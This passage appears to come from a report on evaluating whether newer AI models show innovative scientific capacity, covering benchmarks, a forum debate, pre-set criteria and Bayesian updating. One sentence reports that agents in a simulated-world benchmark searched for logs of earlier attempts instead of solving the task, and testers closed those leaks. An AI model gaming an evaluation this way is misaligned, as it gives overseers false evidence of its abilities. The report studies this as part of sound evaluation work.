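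Failures by models trained on old text are also hard to interpret, because these models are much weaker in general than today's leading models. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, models trained on text from conventional scanning software reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70 percent. They estimate that enough old text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind current models.

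The 1911 cutoff also limits what Hassabis's test can show. In 1907, Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration have equivalent local effects, so texts up to 1911 already contain the starting point of general relativity. The test would show whether a model could complete the theory, but not whether it could have had the first idea.

Simulated worlds avoid the problem of old texts. Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics several virtual planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. 张 reports that it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. The model was specialised, so the result may not apply to research agents. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tests whether agents can find the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules, so even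 here the testers had to close off leaks. One of the agency's two benchmarks reports the best of three runs in each world. The other gives each model 50 attempts, which is better evidence of whether a model can succeed repeatedly.

Mishra, Sahu and colleagues use a less resource-intensive method in *AInstein*, rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. This makes recall harder but doesn't rule it out, since a model may still match the puzzle to a discovery in its training data.

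### Results that other people confirm and use

In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Cole Wyeth wrote that language models had "never done anything important". He argued that they had proved no theorem anyone cared about and written nothing people would want to read in ten years. This standard is attractive because a laboratory that builds on an idea may lose months if the idea is wrong, whereas a rater loses nothing by giving it a high score.

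Abram Demski responded by asking other users for counterexamples. He offered a rumour about a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis until a language model suggested a change that worked. The chemist reportedly could not find the idea online. Demski also cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. He thought this made new insights plausible, though he acknowledged that people already knew the answer.

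Other users offered more examples, and almost every one met a different objection:

- An immunologist praised an idea from OpenAI's o1-pro, but he was a known enthusiast, and nobody had shown that the idea worked.
- Google's AI co-scientist listed five hypotheses, one of which matched an unpublished finding by a team of biologists. But the team had given the system a related paper of its own, and one of several guesses may well sound right to someone who knows the answer.
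- DeepMind's FunSearch found a record-sized solution to a problem in combinatorics, but its language model had written millions of programs inside a larger search system.
- A language model suggested a conjecture to three mathematicians and found a more elegant proof than theirs. But they had proved it first, and had picked the good proof out of many bad ones.

One user defended the last example by arguing that human insight also involves generating half-baked ideas and rejecting most of them. If a model supplies the ideas and people do the rejecting, both deserve some credit. The user warned that giving people all the credit until models could do everything alone would make a gradual improvement look like a sudden jump.

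Months later, Wyeth was still surprised that nobody had offered anything more convincing. But he had told the forum that proving any open conjecture would count, provided nobody had constructed it for the purpose. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to Erdős's problems meet that condition, since Erdős posed them decades before language models existed. Whether AI meets Wyeth's more general standard, "conceptual knowledge production", still depends on whether one shares Mullainathan's opinion of the new abstractions.

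RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) gives two reasons why such disputes last. High exam scores may mean only that the questions were in the model's training data, and judgments of AI art are too subjective to convince most people. A third reason, from the forum debate, is that participants often stated their conditions only after someone had posted an example.

### Criteria fixed in advance

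The team can avoid choosing criteria to fit model B's results by publishing the criteria before those results arrive. For each criterion, the team also needs to specify a result that would count against innovative capacity, or it could explain away every failure.

| Criterion for the gain | Who requires it | What would count against capacity |
|---|---|---|
| It appears when one panel rates both models' ideas blind | Everyone, since otherwise there may be no gain to explain | The gain disappears in the joint rating |
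| It survives execution | Supporters of recombination, because only some combinations work | Model B's ideas lose their lead once someone carries them out |
| It holds on fresh topics at a fixed budget | Those who want new concepts, because recalling a concept is not inventing it | The lead exists only on older topics, or only with more attempts |
| It reaches the best outputs without narrowing the range | Those who want new concepts, because breakthroughs are rare outliers, and supporters of recombination, who need many different combinations | The average rises, but the best ideas don't improve or the number of distinct ideas falls |
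| It recurs across fields | Hassabis, who expects general ability | Model B leads in one field and not in the others |
| It needs less human framing | Wolf, who wants original questions | Model B's lead vanishes when people stop supplying the question |
| Outside confirmation follows | Wyeth, and others who judge by use | Other laboratories test the results and can't reproduce them, or nobody uses them within a period set in advance |

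A study that is too small can't provide evidence for or against innovative capacity. Suppose the team decides that a gain of less than 0.3 points is too small to matter. If the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain after execution runs from −0.2 to 0.2, that counts against capacity. If it runs from −0.4 to 1.2, the team should report that the result is inconclusive.

The criterion on the best outputs matters because an average can rise while the best ideas get worse. In the invented case, the joint panel's averages are 5.3 for model A and 5.9 for model B. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.3 for A's ideas but only 1.0 for B's. In a normal distribution, the best of 100 ideas is about 2.51 standard deviations above the average:

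model A: 5.3 + 2.51 × 1.3 = 8.6

model B: 5.9 + 2.51 × 1.0 = 8.4

A laboratory that can fund only one project would do slightly better with the older model. Bao and colleagues found a narrow "hivemind" among chat models, which is a reason to expect such cases.

Five is a reasonable minimum for the criterion on fields. If the models were equally good and the results in different fields were independent, B would come out ahead in all five only one time in 32.

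The team should report the seven results separately rather than add them into one score, so that readers can see which disagreement remains. If a model met every criterion except the one on framing, supporters of recombination would have good reason to credit it with innovative capacity, but Wolf would not.

### Agents that choose their own questions

Wolf's criterion is hard to test because people usually choose the subject. Even in the study with 936 AI-written papers, human groups set the topics. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a person set only the broad area, with a hint to look at societal problems that can be studied with open data, and an AI agent chose the specific question. Fujimura reported all five runs instead of selecting the best.

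The agent used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It listed technologies that became available since about 2024, looked for problems outside computer science that each might help with, and wrote at least 15 candidate questions per run. It was supposed to drop or revise any question whose answer followed from definitions or that nobody could check against public data. GPT-6 Astra criticised the five best candidates. The agent then picked one, ran the study on a laptop and wrote a paper, which Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed after rerunning the analysis.

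All five runs produced a complete paper without research advice from people, but the questions were less impressive. Four of the five papers used the same kind of recent satellite data, and the last two used the same inventory of American wetlands. Two AI reviewers from other companies gave the papers average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design.

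The agent had been choosing questions partly for novelty and unpredictability, so it seems either to have had no better ones or to have failed to recognise them. The conditions may be part of the reason, since few questions depend on recent technology and also have public data and a public answer key.

Human influence also went beyond the short hint. Fujimura repeatedly changed the instructions during 13 development runs. After he replaced "computer science" with the hint about society, 14 of 15 candidates concerned societal problems, and the chosen study moved from computer caches to pollutants in drinking water. The final instructions were about 7,300 words long, plus a 2,400-word procedure for finding questions. In the first development run, which had no set area or selection procedure, an earlier model thought of two questions, chose a classic probability problem and finished in 12 minutes,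 though it had three hours.

These five runs can't reveal a trend because they all used one research model and only AI models rated the papers. But the team could use them to design a comparison in which models A and B both work from the same instructions, and then again with the area and the question-finding procedure removed. If B's papers were still more novel than A's after the removal, that would be evidence that the newer model depends less on human framing. Counting only the messages that people send during a run would miss most of the help they give.

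### How much each result should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a result should move someone's belief. The hypothesis here is that model B has an innovative capacity that model A lacked. All the probabilities are invented. Suppose an observer starts with a belief of 0.30. A rise in idea ratings has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true, but also 0.7 if it is false, because better prose, recall or selection could produce it. After seeing the rise, the observer's belief should be:

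(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 = 0.36

A rise after execution is harder to get without the capacity. Suppose its probability is 0.6 if the hypothesis is true, since a small study can miss a real gain, and 0.1 if it is false. Starting again from 0.30:

(0.30 × 0.6) / (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

A rise after execution is less likely than a rise in idea ratings if model B has the capacity, yet it shifts the belief seven times as far. The shift depends on how many times more likely a result is if model B has the capacity than if it doesn't. That ratio is 6 for the rise after execution and about 1.3 for the rise in idea ratings.

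If idea ratings did not rise at all, the belief would fall from 0.30 to about 0.13, because nearly every version of the hypothesis predicts at least a rise in ratings. For the other outcomes, assume that the results before and after execution are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. The belief would then fall to 0.20 if ratings rose but the gain disappeared when the ideas were executed, and rise to 0.77 if there was a gain both before and after execution. But if a gain after execution nearly always comes with a gain in idea ratings, the ratings add almost nothing, and the belief would stay near 0.72 when both rise.

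The controls on the ratings make a false rise less likely. If the team uses fresh topics, uniform wording and a random sample, the probability that ratings rise even though the models lack innovative capacity might fall from 0.7 to 0.3. Even if the probability of a rise when the models have that capacity also fell, from 0.9 to 0.8, the same rise in ratings would then increase the estimated probability that they have it from 0.30 to 0.53.

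People with different starting beliefs can use the same calculation. After a rise in the scores of executed work, someone who began at 0.10 should be at 0.40, and someone who began at 0.60 should be at 0.90. A sceptic might instead dispute the 0.1, perhaps because model B was also better at programming. If it were 0.4, the belief would rise only to 0.39. The team can investigate this disagreement by having a single agent carry out both models' ideas. Everyone should write down their probabilities before the results arrive, for the same reason that the criteria have to be fixed.

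### Using the series to forecast

A series of scores would be a poor basis for long-range forecasts, first because it would have so few points. Suppose one panel rates the work of four successive models and gives averages of 4.8, 5.4, 5.2 and 5.7 (also invented). A straight line fitted to these averages rises by 0.25 per model generation and predicts 6.2 for the model two steps ahead. But with only four points, the 95 percent prediction interval runs from 4.2 to 8.1, which includes both a decline and a very large gain.

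Because the scale stops at 10, a trend in average scores must eventually flatten even if the research keeps improving. The steps on the scale may also be unequal, since moving from a known combination to a method without precedent could be much harder than moving from a copy to a small variation. Strengths estimated from pairwise comparisons have no upper limit, but once a new model wins nearly every comparison with an old one, a few odd verdicts can change its estimate a lot.

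Nobody knows how to convert rating points into scientific progress. *Q*, an August 2026 note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared public data on the pace of discovery in several areas. Discovery had accelerated sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematical results, but had not changed dramatically for optimisations. METR calls these observations very loose, and AI companies may be keeping some discoveries private. Still, the differences suggest that a one-point rating gain would not produce the same amount of progress in every field. Where experiments are slow or expensive, better ideas may just have to wait longer to be tested.

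Short-range forecasts about the measurements are more useful, because the team can check them in the next round. For instance, forecasters could estimate the probability that the next model's executed studies will score at least 0.5 points above model B's in a joint blind rating, or that outside laboratories will confirm at least three of its 40 proposals within two years. The team can score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. After several rounds, the scores would show whether people who trust idea ratings predict confirmed results better than people who ignore the ratings.
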